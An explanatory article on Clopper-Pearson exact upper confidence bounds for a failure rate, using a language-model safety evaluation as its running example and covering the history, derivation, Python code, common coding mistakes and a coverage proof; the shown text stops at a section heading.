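# Clopper-Pearson exact confidence bounds on a failure rate

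## What a pass/fail test says about a failure rate

A Clopper-Pearson bound is an upper limit on an unknown failure rate, calculated from the number of trials in a test and the number that failed. Clopper and Pearson set out the method in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). Statisticians call it "exact" only in the sense that the limit falls below the true rate in at most a chosen share of repeated tests, whatever the true rate is and however small the test. Approximate methods do not guarantee this, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators insist on an exact method for that reason.

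Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a language model gives dangerous instructions to a user who asks for them. An evaluator draws 100 requests at random from a large pool, gives each one to the model in a new conversation, and marks each answer as a pass or a failure. Two answers fail. The evaluator wants to use these results to estimate how often the model's future answers would fail.

### The binomial model

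Each request with its answer is one trial. The true failure rate, R, is the probability that a trial drawn the way the test draws them ends in failure. R depends on both the model and the pool of requests, so a pool of cruder requests would give the same model a different R. A language model can also answer the same request differently on different days, so R averages over the randomness in the model's answers as well as in the draw of requests. If k of n trials fail, the estimated failure rate is k/n, here 2/100, or 2%.

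If every trial has the same probability R of failing, and no trial's result affects another's, then k follows the binomial distribution. The formula takes two steps. Pick any particular set of j trials. The probability that exactly those trials fail and all the others pass is R multiplied by itself j times, times (1 − R) multiplied by itself n − j times. There are $\binom{n}{j}$ ways to pick j trials out of n, and each way has the same probability, so

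$$\Pr(k = j) = \binom{n}{j} R^{j} (1-R)^{n-j}.$$

If the failure rate R is 0.05, the probability that two particular trials out of 100 fail and the other 98 pass is 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸, or about 0.0000164. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the probability of exactly two failures is 8.1%.

Most statistical models are approximations, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out that a user of the binomial can often be sure it describes the situation accurately. The evaluator above can be fairly sure, because random draws and fresh conversations make the trials independent and give each the same chance of failure. An evaluator who writes 20 requests and rewords each one five times can't be sure of that, and the bound may then lose its guarantee.

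### The distribution function and its inverse

The distribution function of a random quantity gives the probability that the quantity is at most a given value. For the estimated rate it is a sum of binomial terms:

$$F_R(x) = \Pr(k/n \le x) = \sum_{j \le nx} \binom{n}{j} R^{j} (1-R)^{n-j}.$$

With n = 100 and R = 0.05, the low end looks like this.

| Failures | Estimated rate | Probability of exactly this many | Distribution function |
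|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 14.0% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 18.0% | 61.6% |

So a model that really fails one time in twenty will show two failures or fewer in about one test out of eight.

The inverse distribution function runs the other way, from a probability back to a value of the estimated rate. There is a small complication. The estimated rate can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so the distribution function climbs in steps, and most probabilities fall between two steps. No value of the estimated rate has a distribution function of exactly 5%, for example: 0.01 gives 3.7%, and the next value gives 11.8%. The usual convention is to take the smallest value whose distribution function reaches the probability in question:

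$$F_R^{-1}(p) = \min\{x : F_R(x) \ge p\}.$$

The inverse is 0.01 at p = 0.03, 0.02 at p = 0.05, and 0.05 at p = 0.5. Going from 5% to a value and back gives 11.8%. With a continuous quantity, the round trip would return the starting number. Much of the awkwardness of bounds on a failure rate comes from this mismatch.

### Why zero failures is not a zero rate

If a test has 0 failures in 100 trials, the estimated failure rate is 0, but the true rate R could still be well above zero. The binomial formula for j = 0 gives the probability of a clean test as (1 − R)¹⁰⁰. A model with R = 0.1% passes all 100 trials 90% of the time. The chance of a clean test is still 37% at R = 1% and 13% at R = 2%. It drops just below 5% at R = 3%, and a clean test starts to be surprising only around that rate.

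More trials with no failures narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but no number of trials can rule out every rate above zero, because for any n there is a positive failure rate R small enough that n trials with no failures are nearly certain. A model that fails on one request in a thousand will usually pass this test with no failures, but if it answers a million such requests a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day.

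The result of 2 failures in 100 is also consistent with a wide range of failure rates, both above and below 2%. If R were 5%, a test would show two or fewer failures 12% of the time. If R were 0.5%, it would show two or more failures 9% of the time. Neither would be much of a coincidence, though the two rates differ by a factor of ten.

### Confidence bounds, error level and coverage

What the evaluator can offer in place of "the rate is 2%" is a ceiling. A confidence bound is a rule, settled before the test, that assigns an upper limit U to every possible count of failures from 0 to n. Some rules are better than others, and statisticians judge them by coverage: for a given R, the probability over repeated tests that the bound is at least R. To compute it, add up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose bound is high enough:

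$$\text{coverage}(R) = \sum_{j:\,U(j) \ge R} \Pr(k = j).$$

The error level, δ, is the largest share of repeated tests in which the bound may fall below R. The evaluator chooses it, and a common choice is 0.05. A rule meets the error level if its coverage is at least 1 − δ at every R between 0 and 1. It has to be every R because the evaluator doesn't know which one is the true one. (If she did, she wouldn't need the test.)

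The estimated rate k/n is a very poor upper bound by this standard. When R is 5%, the table above gives a 43.6% chance that k/n is 4% or lower, and so too low to be a valid ceiling. A rule that always reports U = 1 has perfect coverage but gives no information about R. The Clopper-Pearson rule, whose formula comes from the binomial distribution function, gives an upper bound of 3.0% for no failures in 100, 4.7% for one and 6.2% for two. At R = 5%, the bound is therefore too low only when the test shows no failures or one, which happens in 3.7% of tests, so the coverage is 96.3%. Statisticians call the bound conservative because its coverage exceeds the required 95%.

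### What is random and what is fixed

In the statement "R is at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence", the 95% describes how often the bound U would be at or above R if the trials were drawn again many times. R is fixed but unknown. U varies because it depends on k, which is random because the trials are drawn at random. People very often read the statement as "there is a 95% probability that R is at most 6.2%", but that doesn't follow from the definition of coverage.

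Jerzy Neyman, the Polish statistician who coined the term "confidence interval", argued in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) that not knowing a parameter does not make it a random variable. He compared it to the thousandth decimal of π, a fixed digit that he didn't know. He then imagined that a sample had given limits of 1 and 2, and asked whether the probability that the parameter lies between them is the chosen confidence level, such as 99%. His answer was "obviously in the negative". The probability is one if the parameter lies between the limits and zero if it doesn't.

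The guarantee applies to the evaluator's procedure over many tests. Neyman justified it by arguing that a statistician who always follows the rule will be right in about the promised share of cases over the long run, even if the cases don't resemble each other. The cases could be a thousand tests of a thousand different models, each with its own R and n, provided the probability model holds in each test. With the Clopper-Pearson bound at δ = 0.05, at most about 50 of the thousand bounds should be too low, but the evaluator can't tell which ones from the 95% confidence level.

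To get a probability for R itself, she would need a prior, which is a distribution over the possible values of R before the test, and Bayes' theorem to update it. This is legitimate, but two evaluators with different priors will get different answers from the same 2 in 100. Neyman was drawn to coverage because it holds whatever the prior.

### An upper limit or an interval

Textbooks mostly present confidence limits in pairs, a lower and an upper. A safety claim usually has only one direction. "This model gives dangerous instructions in at most 7% of such requests" is false if R is 9%, and it is perfectly true if R is 0.01%. Nobody is harmed when the true rate is lower than the evaluator feared. A two-sided 95% interval nevertheless reserves half of its error for that case, 2.5% on each side, and pays for it with a higher ceiling. For 2 failures in 100 the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval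 runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, while the one-sided bound at the same total error is 6.2%. (The lower limit comes into its own for the opposite claim, when someone wants to show that a model fails at least so often.)

The evaluator has to make this choice before she sees the result. If she normally reports a two-sided interval but switches to the one-sided bound after a clean test, because the rate can't be below zero, she can be wrong more than the promised 5% of the time. Suppose R = 3%. A clean test then gives an upper bound of 2.95%, which is too low, and this happens 4.8% of the time. A test with eight or more failures gives a lower bound above 3%, which is too high, and this happens 1.1% of the time. In total, she is wrong 5.8% of the time. StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, dropped a special rule of this general kind in August 2007 because it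 brought coverage below 95% for some true rates. Its author concluded that the choice must apply "no matter what the observed value turns out to be".

### The 1934 paper

MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (C)* traces interval statements about the probability of success in repeated trials to Laplace, who used a prior in 1774, and Lagrange, who made one without a prior in 1776. By the early twentieth century, the usual practice was to report an estimate plus or minus its probable error, an older relative of the standard error. Clopper and Pearson opened by objecting that it was hard to define exactly what probability attached to the resulting limits, and hard to know how far wrong the probable error might be, since it was also calculated from the sample.

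Clopper and Pearson considered a large population in which an unknown proportion of the members has some characteristic. A sample of n contains x members with the characteristic, and the statistician wants two limits for the proportion. They defined confidence as it is defined today, by how often the prediction is correct "in the long run of statistical experience". Their paper ran to ten pages in the December 1934 issue of *Biometrika*, according to the journal's listing, and included charts that spared readers much of the arithmetic. The charts showed a pair of curves for each sample size. The reader found the observed proportion on one axis, followed the line from that point, and read off the two limits where it crossed the curves.

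The phrase "confidence or fiducial" in Clopper and Pearson's title refers to two sources. R. A. Fisher, the leading British statistician of the day, had published his fiducial argument in 1930. In the reconstruction given by Zabell (1992), *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, the argument starts with a continuous statistic whose distribution depends on one unknown parameter. For each value of the parameter, there is a level that the statistic exceeds in 5% of samples. Once the statistic is observed, one finds the parameter value for which this level equals the observed statistic. The true parameter will be lower than that value in exactly 5% of samples, and the argument requires no prior. Clopper and Pearson credited Fisher with making the problem of estimation tractable in this way.

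Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, developed the same idea through a different construction and gave it its lasting name. For each possible value of the parameter, he marked off a range of results that would occur with at least the chosen probability, and he joined the ends of these ranges to form a "confidence belt". The limits for an observed result are the points where a line through that result crosses the edges of the belt. He avoided the word "fiducial" because he thought Fisher's "fiducial probability" had misled people into looking for a new kind of probability. In a footnote, he pointed to the Clopper and Pearson paper, then in print, which covers proportions and includes charts of belts for different sample sizes.

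Neyman believed at the time that he was restating and extending Fisher's work, and Fisher partly agreed. *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018) recounts that in the discussion, much to Pearson's relief, Fisher called the generalization "a wide and very handsome one". But he objected to limits that waste information in the sample, and he doubted that the argument would extend safely to several unknown parameters. Neither concern applies to a failure count, because there is only one unknown rate and, with independent trials, k contains all the sample's information about it.

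Fisher's remaining objection concerned binomial counts. His own argument required a continuous statistic, and a count of failures is discrete. Neyman had conceded in his paper that for a binomial count the probability of a correct statement can only be held at or above the chosen level, whereas for a continuous measurement it can equal that level exactly. Fisher asked whether exact probability statements were really impossible for such data and, if so, whether Neyman's inequality was at least the tightest one available. Zabell describes Neyman's 1935 answer as largely negative. That same year Fisher, who by then had fallen out permanently with Neyman, got around the difficulty in some cases by converting the discrete quantity into a continuous one.

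## Deriving the upper bound from the binomial distribution

Clopper and Pearson published charts, but the upper bound can be found by solving one equation. An evaluator has seen 2 failures in 100 trials. For any failure rate R, she can calculate the probability of seeing two or fewer failures. Such a result would be almost impossible if R were 50%, but unsurprising if R were 3%. The probability falls as R rises between these rates, and the upper bound is the value of R at which it equals the error level δ.

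The upper bound U is the largest R for which a result of k failures or fewer still has probability at least δ:

$$U = \max\{R : \Pr(K \le k \mid R) \ge \delta\}, \qquad \Pr(K \le k \mid R) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} R^{j} (1-R)^{n-j}.$$

Here K is the random number of failures in n trials, k is the number the evaluator saw, and the bar means "if the true failure rate is R". Unlike the table in the previous section, which varied the number of failures with R fixed at 5%, this one varies R with the result fixed at two or fewer failures in 100 trials.

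| True failure rate R | Probability of at most 2 failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92.1% |
| 2% | 67.7% |
| 3% | 42.0% |
| 4% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 11.8% |
| 6% | 5.7% |
| 7% | 2.6% |

At δ = 0.05, the result is compatible with a failure rate of 6% but not 7%. The probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures falls to 5% at R = 6.16%, so U = 6.16%.

The words "or fewer" are needed because any particular count becomes improbable once the test is large enough. Suppose 2,000 trials out of 100,000 fail. The best-fitting rate is 2%, and even at that rate the probability of exactly 2,000 failures is only 0.9%. A rule requiring the exact count to have a probability of at least 5% would therefore exclude every rate. The probability of 2,000 or fewer failures at R = 2% is just over one half, so a 5% threshold on that probability keeps the best-fitting rate.

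### Why there is only one crossing point

The table suggests that the probability falls steadily as R rises. If it could fall below δ and then climb back, reporting "the largest R" would be strange, because some lower rates would be less compatible with the result than U is. The probability cannot climb back because its derivative with respect to R is never positive.

Take one term of the sum, the probability of exactly j failures. R appears in it twice, so the product rule gives two parts:

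$$\frac{d}{dR}\binom{n}{j}R^{j}(1-R)^{n-j} = n\binom{n-1}{j-1}R^{j-1}(1-R)^{n-j} - n\binom{n-1}{j}R^{j}(1-R)^{n-1-j}.$$

For j = 0 the positive part is zero, and for j = n the negative part is. The negative part for any j is the same expression as the positive part for j + 1. When we add up the derivatives from j = 0 to j = k, each negative part cancels the next positive part, and only the last negative part survives:

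$$\frac{d}{dR}\Pr(K \le k \mid R) = -\,n\binom{n-1}{k}R^{k}(1-R)^{n-1-k}.$$

For k < n and 0 < R < 1, every factor on the right is positive, so the derivative is negative and the probability strictly decreases as R increases.

The formula can also be read as n times the probability of exactly k failures in n − 1 trials. If R rises by a tiny amount h, each trial has a chance h of switching from a pass to a failure. A switch raises the total from k to k + 1 only if the other n − 1 trials had exactly k failures, and any of the n trials could switch.

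At R = 0 no trial can fail, so the probability of at most k failures is 1. At R = 1 every trial fails, so for k below n the probability is 0. A continuous function that falls strictly from 1 to 0 takes each value in between exactly once. So for every k below n there is exactly one solution of

$$\Pr(K \le k \mid U) = \delta,$$

and it is the upper bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* uses this equation as the definition. According to Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, the name "exact" comes from the fact that such equations contain the binomial distribution itself and no approximation to it.

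The derivative also helps calculate the upper bound. At R = 6%, the probability of at most two failures is 5.66% and the derivative is −4.32. To lower the probability by 0.66 percentage points, to 5%, R should have to rise by 0.66/4.32, or about 0.15 percentage points. This single step gives an upper bound of about 6.15%, which is very close to the exact value.

When k = n, the equation has no solution. If all 100 trials fail, for example, the probability of at most 100 failures is 1 at every R, so it never falls to δ. The largest-R definition still gives U = 1, which is sensible because a model that has failed every trial may well fail every time.

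### The same bound from the distribution function of the estimated rate

Some papers on language models write the bound in terms of the estimated rate and not the count. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use it in a method for deciding which of a model's answers to withhold. They start from the distribution function of the estimated rate, which the previous section called F with a subscript R, and define the bound as

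$$U = \sup\{R \in [0,1] : F_R(k/n) \ge \delta\}.$$

This is the same bound. K/n is at most k/n exactly when K is at most k, so F at k/n equals the probability in the table above. The supremum of a set is the smallest number that no member exceeds. Since the probability changes continuously with R, the set includes its supremum, which is therefore its largest member.

Wang and colleagues also state that the distribution function, evaluated at the bound, equals δ. This is true for every k below n, but when k = n the function equals 1. Their conclusion still holds, because the bound is then also 1 and a failure rate can't exceed 1.

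"Inverting the distribution function" often confuses readers because it can refer to three different calculations. F depends on a value of the estimated rate and a value of R, and either can be solved for. The third calculation, used in software, inverts the distribution function of a different distribution.

| Calculation | Known | Probability supplied | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for the estimated rate | R = 5%, n = 100 | 5% | an estimated rate of 0.02 |
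| Solve for the true rate | k/n = 0.02, n = 100 | 5% | a true rate of 6.16% |
| Inverse beta function | k = 2, n = 100 | 95% | a true rate of 6.16% |

Solving for the estimated rate gives the inverse distribution function from the previous section. The evaluator can't use it to find her bound, since she would have to know R already. (COIN does use an inverse of this kind, but only in its proof that the bound covers R, where it is legitimate to reason about a fixed R that nobody knows.)

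The Clopper-Pearson method uses the observed result and a chosen δ to solve for a value R of the true rate. Since R can take any value between 0 and 1, δ can be recovered exactly from R, which was not possible with the estimated rate. For example, δ = 5% gives R = 6.16%, and working back from that R gives exactly 5%. The estimated rate still moves in steps, which is why the bound's coverage usually exceeds 1 − δ.

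### The beta distribution

The inverse beta function gives the same 6.16% because of a fact about random numbers. A beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at t is proportional to $t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}$.

Suppose a computer draws n independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each number has probability R of falling below R, so the count of numbers below R has the same binomial distribution as the evaluator's failure count.

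Now sort the numbers from smallest to largest. At most k of them lie below R exactly when the (k+1)-th smallest is R or more. With the five numbers 0.03, 0.21, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.90 and R = 0.3, for example, two numbers lie below R, and the third smallest, 0.44, exceeds it. If the third smallest had been under 0.3, at least three numbers would have been. So

$$\Pr(K \le k \mid R) = \Pr\big((k+1)\text{-th smallest} > R\big).$$

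(The chance that a number equals R exactly is zero, so it makes no difference whether the right-hand side has "exceeds" or "is at least".)

What remains is the distribution of the (k+1)-th smallest number. For it to fall in a tiny interval from t to t + h, one of the n numbers has to land in that interval, k of the other n − 1 have to land below t, and the rest have to land above. There are n choices for the number in the interval, which gets there with probability h. The other n − 1 split in the right way with a binomial probability. Multiplying these and dividing by h gives the density

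$$n\binom{n-1}{k}t^{k}(1-t)^{n-1-k}.$$

This is the density of a beta distribution with a = k + 1 and b = n − k. It is also the negative of the derivative from the earlier subsection, because when R rises slightly, the chance that the (k+1)-th smallest number exceeds R falls by the chance that this number lies between the old and new values of R.

The rest is substitution. At R = U the probability of at most k failures is δ, so the (k+1)-th smallest number exceeds U with probability δ and lies at or below it with probability 1 − δ. In other words, U is the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k), the value that a quantity with this distribution stays at or below with probability 1 − δ:

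$$U = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\ k+1,\ n-k), \qquad k < n.$$

For 2 failures in 100, the relevant distribution is Beta(3, 98), which is the distribution of the third smallest of 100 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That third smallest number averages 3/101, or just under 3%, and is 6.16% or less in 95% of such sets.

The derivation treats R as a fixed number and uses no prior. Beta(3, 98) describes the sorted random numbers, so it isn't a posterior distribution, which would give the probability of each value of R after the test. A Bayesian calculation can still produce the same bound, using a prior that Hofer and Held identify as Beta(1, 0). Its density is proportional to 1/(1 − R), which rises without limit as R approaches 1. The area under it is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution, and few people would choose it to describe what they believe about a model.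 A flat prior, under which every R is equally likely, gives the 0.95 quantile of Beta(3, 99), a slightly lower bound of 6.10%. This is also the Clopper-Pearson bound for 2 failures in 101 trials, so switching to a flat prior lowers the bound by the same amount as adding one trial without a failure.

### Computing the bound

Standard libraries include the beta quantile. Wang and colleagues name the function in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, and the one in the statistical language R. In Python the whole calculation is

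```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def upper_bound(k, n, delta=0.05):
    if k == n:
        return 1.0
    return beta.ppf(1 - delta, k + 1, n - k)
```

and in R it is `qbeta(1 - delta, k + 1, n - k)`. The Python function handles k = n by itself because the second beta parameter would be zero there, and SciPy returns "not a number" for that.

Bisection can also find the quantile using only the binomial distribution, which makes it a good check on the result from the beta quantile function. The probability of at most k failures falls as R rises, so evaluating it once at any trial value of R is enough to tell whether U is above or below that value.

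```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def upper_bound_by_bisection(k, n, delta=0.05):
    if k == n:
        return 1.0
    low, high = k / n, 1.0
    while high - low > 1e-9:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if binom.cdf(k, n, mid) >= delta:
            low = mid
        else:
            high = mid
    return high
```

For 2 failures in 100, the search starts between 2% and 100%. At the midpoint, 51%, the probability of two or fewer failures is almost zero, so U must be lower. The next midpoints, 26.5%, 14.25% and 8.13%, are also too high, the last with a probability of 1.0%. At 5.06% the probability is 11.3%, so U must be higher. At 6.59% it is 3.6%, so U must be lower. After these six steps, U is known to lie between 5.06% and 6.59%. It takes 30 steps to bring the gap under one part in a billion. The function returns the upper end of the gap, so any remaining error can only make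 the bound slightly too high.

COIN's search also starts from k/n, which is safe for any δ up to one half. When R equals k/n, the median of the binomial distribution is k, so the probability of k failures or fewer is at least 50%, and U can't be lower than k/n. For a larger δ, which would be unusual for an upper limit, the search should start from zero.

For those who would like a formula they can evaluate by hand, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* derives an approximate one. With $\hat{p}$ for the estimated rate k/n and z for the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 at δ = 0.05, it reads

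$$U \approx \hat{p} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} + \frac{(1-2\hat{p})z^{2} + 2 - \hat{p}}{3n}.$$

The paper recommends the approximation for about 40 trials or more, but it is least accurate at the low failure counts that safety tests are likely to produce. At 50 trials, the paper claims two correct decimal places except when the count is 0, 1, 2 or n. For 2 failures in 100 trials, the formula gives 5.83%, a third of a percentage point below the exact bound. The approximation therefore lacks the exact bound's guarantee, and there is little reason to accept that when the exact bound takes one line of code with the beta function.

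### The numbers for 100 trials

With no failures, the sum has a single term and the equation has an explicit solution:

$$(1-U)^{n} = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the hundredth root of 0.05 is 0.9705, so U is 2.95%. When n is large, U is close to −ln(δ)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, many people remember this as "three divided by the number of trials", which here gives 3%, slightly above the exact value. At δ = 0.05 the shortcut always exceeds the exact value, so it is safe to use.

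With one failure, the equation is $(1-U)^{100} + 100\,U(1-U)^{99} = 0.05$, and its solution is 4.66%. With two failures, the solution is 6.16%. To check this, add three probabilities at R = 6.16%: 0.9384¹⁰⁰, or 0.17%, for no failures; 100 × 0.0616 × 0.9384⁹⁹, or 1.14%, for exactly one; and 4,950 × 0.0616² × 0.9384⁹⁸, or 3.70%, for exactly two. The total is 5.01%, just above the error level, so 6.16% is a compatible rate. At R = 6.17% the total is 4.97%, so that rate is not compatible. To more digits, U is 6.162%.

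The first failure raises the bound by 1.71 percentage points and the second by 1.50, while each raises the estimated rate by only 1 point. A stricter error level also raises the bound, but only moderately. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound for two failures from 6.16% to 8.14%.

### The lower bound and the two-sided interval

To show that a model fails at least so often, the evaluator turns the argument round. High counts are now the surprising ones. The lower bound L is the smallest R for which a result of k failures or more still has probability at least δ. For k above zero it solves

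$$\Pr(K \ge k \mid L) = \delta,$$

and for k = 0 it is zero. The random numbers from the beta proof give the solution here too: at least k of them lie below L exactly when the k-th smallest does, so L is the δ quantile of Beta(k, n−k+1). It isn't even necessary to derive this separately. A lower bound on the failure rate is one minus an upper bound on the pass rate, so the upper-bound function applied to 98 passes in 100 gives 99.64%, and L for 2 failures is 0.36%.

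The two-sided interval uses both limits and splits the error equally between them. At δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of each limit's equation is therefore 2.5% instead of 5%. The results for 100 trials are as follows.

| Failures | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 90% interval | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 0 to 2.95% | 0 to 3.62% |
| 1 | 4.66% | 0.05% to 4.66% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
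| 2 | 6.16% | 0.36% to 6.16% | 0.24% to 7.04% |

The one-sided 95% bound is the upper end of the two-sided 90% interval. The 90% interval allows 5% error at each end, so its upper end solves the same equation as the one-sided bound. In general, the one-sided bound with error level δ is the upper end of the two-sided interval with error level 2δ. An evaluator whose software offers only two-sided intervals can compute the 90% interval and ignore the lower end.

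The phrase "95% upper limit" can mean either the upper endpoint of a two-sided 95% interval or a one-sided 95% bound. COIN first states the two-sided interval, with δ/2 at each end, and then describes the one-sided bound as its upper endpoint. For 2 failures in 100, that endpoint is 7.04%. The formula Wang and colleagues then use has δ in place of δ/2 and gives the correct one-sided bound, 6.16%. COIN's description matches this formula only if the same substitution is made in the interval.

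Using 7.04% as a one-sided bound is still valid, but it limits the error probability to 2.5% when the evaluator wanted 5%, so she may fail a model that should have passed. The opposite mistake is worse, because reporting a one-sided 95% lower bound and a one-sided 95% upper bound together as a "95% interval" guarantees only 90% coverage.

Hofer and Held give a medical example, from a study of home tests for Covid-19. Out of 248 people without the infection, 246 tested negative, as they should have, and 2 tested positive. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of correct results runs from 97.1% to 99.9%. Subtracting from 100% turns this into an interval for the false-alarm rate, from 0.1% to 2.9%. Someone who cared only about a ceiling on false alarms could have quoted the one-sided 95% bound, which is 2.5%. (The same two failures in 100 trials gave 6.2%.)

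### Fewer than k, or at most k

The upper bound is the largest R for which the probability of at most k failures is at least δ. Replacing "at most" with "fewer than" is a serious error because it drops the probability of exactly k failures, which supplied 3.70 of the 5.01 percentage points in the check above. Someone used to continuous measurements might make this mistake, because the two wordings are equivalent when every exact value has probability zero.

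With the strict inequality, the bound for 2 failures solves the equation for at most 1 failure, which gives 4.66%. Every other positive count likewise gets the bound for one failure fewer. With 0 failures there is no bound, because fewer than zero failures is impossible at every R, so no rate meets the condition. The error rate can be much higher than the 5% maximum the evaluator believes she has set. If the true failure rate is 5%, a test shows two failures or fewer 11.8% of the time, and each time the mistaken rule returns either a bound below 5% or no bound.

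*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) applies the bound to the number of answers that a language model should generate for each question. It defines the bound with "at most", describing the distribution function as the likelihood that the empirical error rate is "no greater than" a given value. Any paper or code that implements the method should be checked for the same definition. In SciPy, `binom.cdf(k, n, R)` already includes exactly k failures, so subtracting one from k wrongly leaves that case out. With the beta function, the same error comes from using the parameters of the lower bound, k and n − k + 1, instead of k + 1 and n − k. The quickest way to find the error is to test the code with no failures, because correct code returns 2.95% for 0 in 100 and faulty code returns no usable number.

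Rounding can cause a rarer version of the mistake. SAFER's formula recovers the count by multiplying the estimated rate by the number of trials and rounding up. The exact product is already a whole number, but computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In double-precision arithmetic, 7/100 times 100 is 7.000000000000001, which rounds up to 8, adding a failure that never happened and making the bound too high. If code rounds down instead, it can lose a failure and make the bound too low, as the strict inequality does. For example, 29/100 times 100 is 28.999999999999996, which rounds down to 28. Code that keeps k as a whole number from the start avoids both errors.

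## Why the bound covers the true failure rate

The Clopper-Pearson bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every true failure rate and every sample size. With U(k) for the bound that goes with k failures, the claim is

$$\Pr(U(K) \ge R \mid R) \ge 1-\delta \qquad \text{for every } R \text{ and } n.$$

Because R is fixed and only K is random, we can assume any true value for R and calculate how often the bound falls below it. The trials must be independent and each fail with probability R, and the evaluator must choose n and δ before the test.

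### A proof by counting failures

With R = 5% and 100 trials, the bound is too low only if the test has zero or one failure, as the first section showed.

For the general proof, suppose that the bound for some count k is below R. By definition, U(k) is the largest rate at which k failures or fewer have a probability of at least δ. R is larger than that, so at R the probability must be less than δ:

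$$U(k) < R \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr(K \le k \mid R) < \delta.$$

Let c be the highest count whose bound is below R. (If no count has a bound below R, the bound is never too low at this R and there is nothing left to prove.) Every test that gives too low a bound has c failures or fewer, so

$$\Pr(U(K) < R \mid R) \le \Pr(K \le c \mid R) < \delta.$$

The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition of the bound. The evaluator rules out a failure rate only if a result at least as good as hers would be improbable at that rate. She therefore rules out the true rate only when she gets an improbably good result, and the definition limits how often that can happen.

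The first inequality is really an equality. Let the critical count c be the largest number of failures that gives a bound below R. The bound never falls as the count rises, so every count up to c gives a bound below R, and the chance of too low a bound is exactly the probability of c or fewer failures. The critical count is 1 when R is 5% and 41 when R is 50%. When R is 2%, there is no critical count, because even a test with no failures gives a bound of 2.95%.

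The probability of k failures or fewer falls as R rises. The proof doesn't use this fact, but we need it to compute the bound and, below, to show that no similar rule can give a lower bound.

### The same guarantee from the inverse distribution function

Wang and colleagues prove the guarantee in an appendix to *COIN* by a different route, through the distribution function of the estimated rate, F with subscript R, and its inverse. For a fixed R they define the δ quantile as

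$$q = \sup\{x : F_R(x) \le \delta\}.$$

The first section defined the inverse slightly differently, as the smallest x at which the distribution function reaches δ. Both definitions give q = 0.02 when n = 100, R = 5% and δ = 0.05, because the distribution function stays at 3.7% from 0.01 up to 0.02, where it jumps to 11.8%.

The argument then has three steps:

1. If U is below R, then the distribution function at the estimated rate is below δ.
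2. If the distribution function at the estimated rate is below δ, then the estimated rate is below q.
3. The probability that the estimated rate is below q is at most δ.

Whenever one event implies another, the first can't be the more probable of the two. So the steps link up as

$$\Pr(U < R) \le \Pr\big(F_R(K/n) < \delta\big) \le \Pr(K/n < q) \le \delta,$$

and subtracting from 1 gives the coverage.

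Step 1 is the same implication as in the counting proof, written in different notation, because the distribution function at k/n is the probability of k or fewer failures.

Step 2 requires the estimated rate to be strictly less than q, but the definition of q directly gives only that it is at most q. The strict inequality holds because the distribution function is flat between possible values of the estimated rate. If the function is below δ at 0.01, it is still below δ at 0.015 and 0.019, so q must be larger than 0.01. COIN uses the strict inequality without explaining it.

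For step 3, let v be the highest possible value of the estimated rate below q. The distribution function at v equals the probability that the estimated rate is strictly below q, and by the definition of q it is at most δ. In the example, v is 0.01 and the probability is 3.7%.

Here are the steps for each low count, with R = 5% and 100 trials.

| Failures | Bound | Distribution function at this rate | Bound below 5%? | Distribution function below 5%? | Estimated rate below 0.02? |
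|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 0.6% | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 4.66% | 3.7% | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 6.16% | 11.8% | no | no | no |
| 3 | 7.57% | 25.8% | no | no | no |

The three conditions pick out the same tests, so the first two inequalities in the chain are equalities. Only the last is strict, with a probability of 3.7% against a limit of 5%. The first two are equalities at every R except those that coincide with one of the bounds. At R equal to the bound for one failure, 4.66%, the distribution function at 0.01 is exactly 5%, so q is still 0.02 and step 3 reaches the 5% limit. But the bound is then too low only after a test with no failures, which has a probability of 0.8%. The first section's definition of the inverse gives 0.01 at that rate, which keeps the first two inequalities as equalities.

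### Why "strictly below" matters

At R = 5%, the chance of an estimated rate strictly below 0.02 is 3.7%. The chance of an estimated rate of 0.02 or lower is 11.8%, more than twice the error level, because 8.1% of tests give exactly 0.02. With a continuous measurement the two chances would be equal, but here replacing "below" with "at or below" would make the third step invalid, and the proof would no longer guarantee 95% coverage.

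Coding the bound with "fewer than k failures" loses the same 8.1%. In both cases, the guarantee holds only if a result exactly on the boundary still gives a bound of at least R.

### Two slips in the published proof

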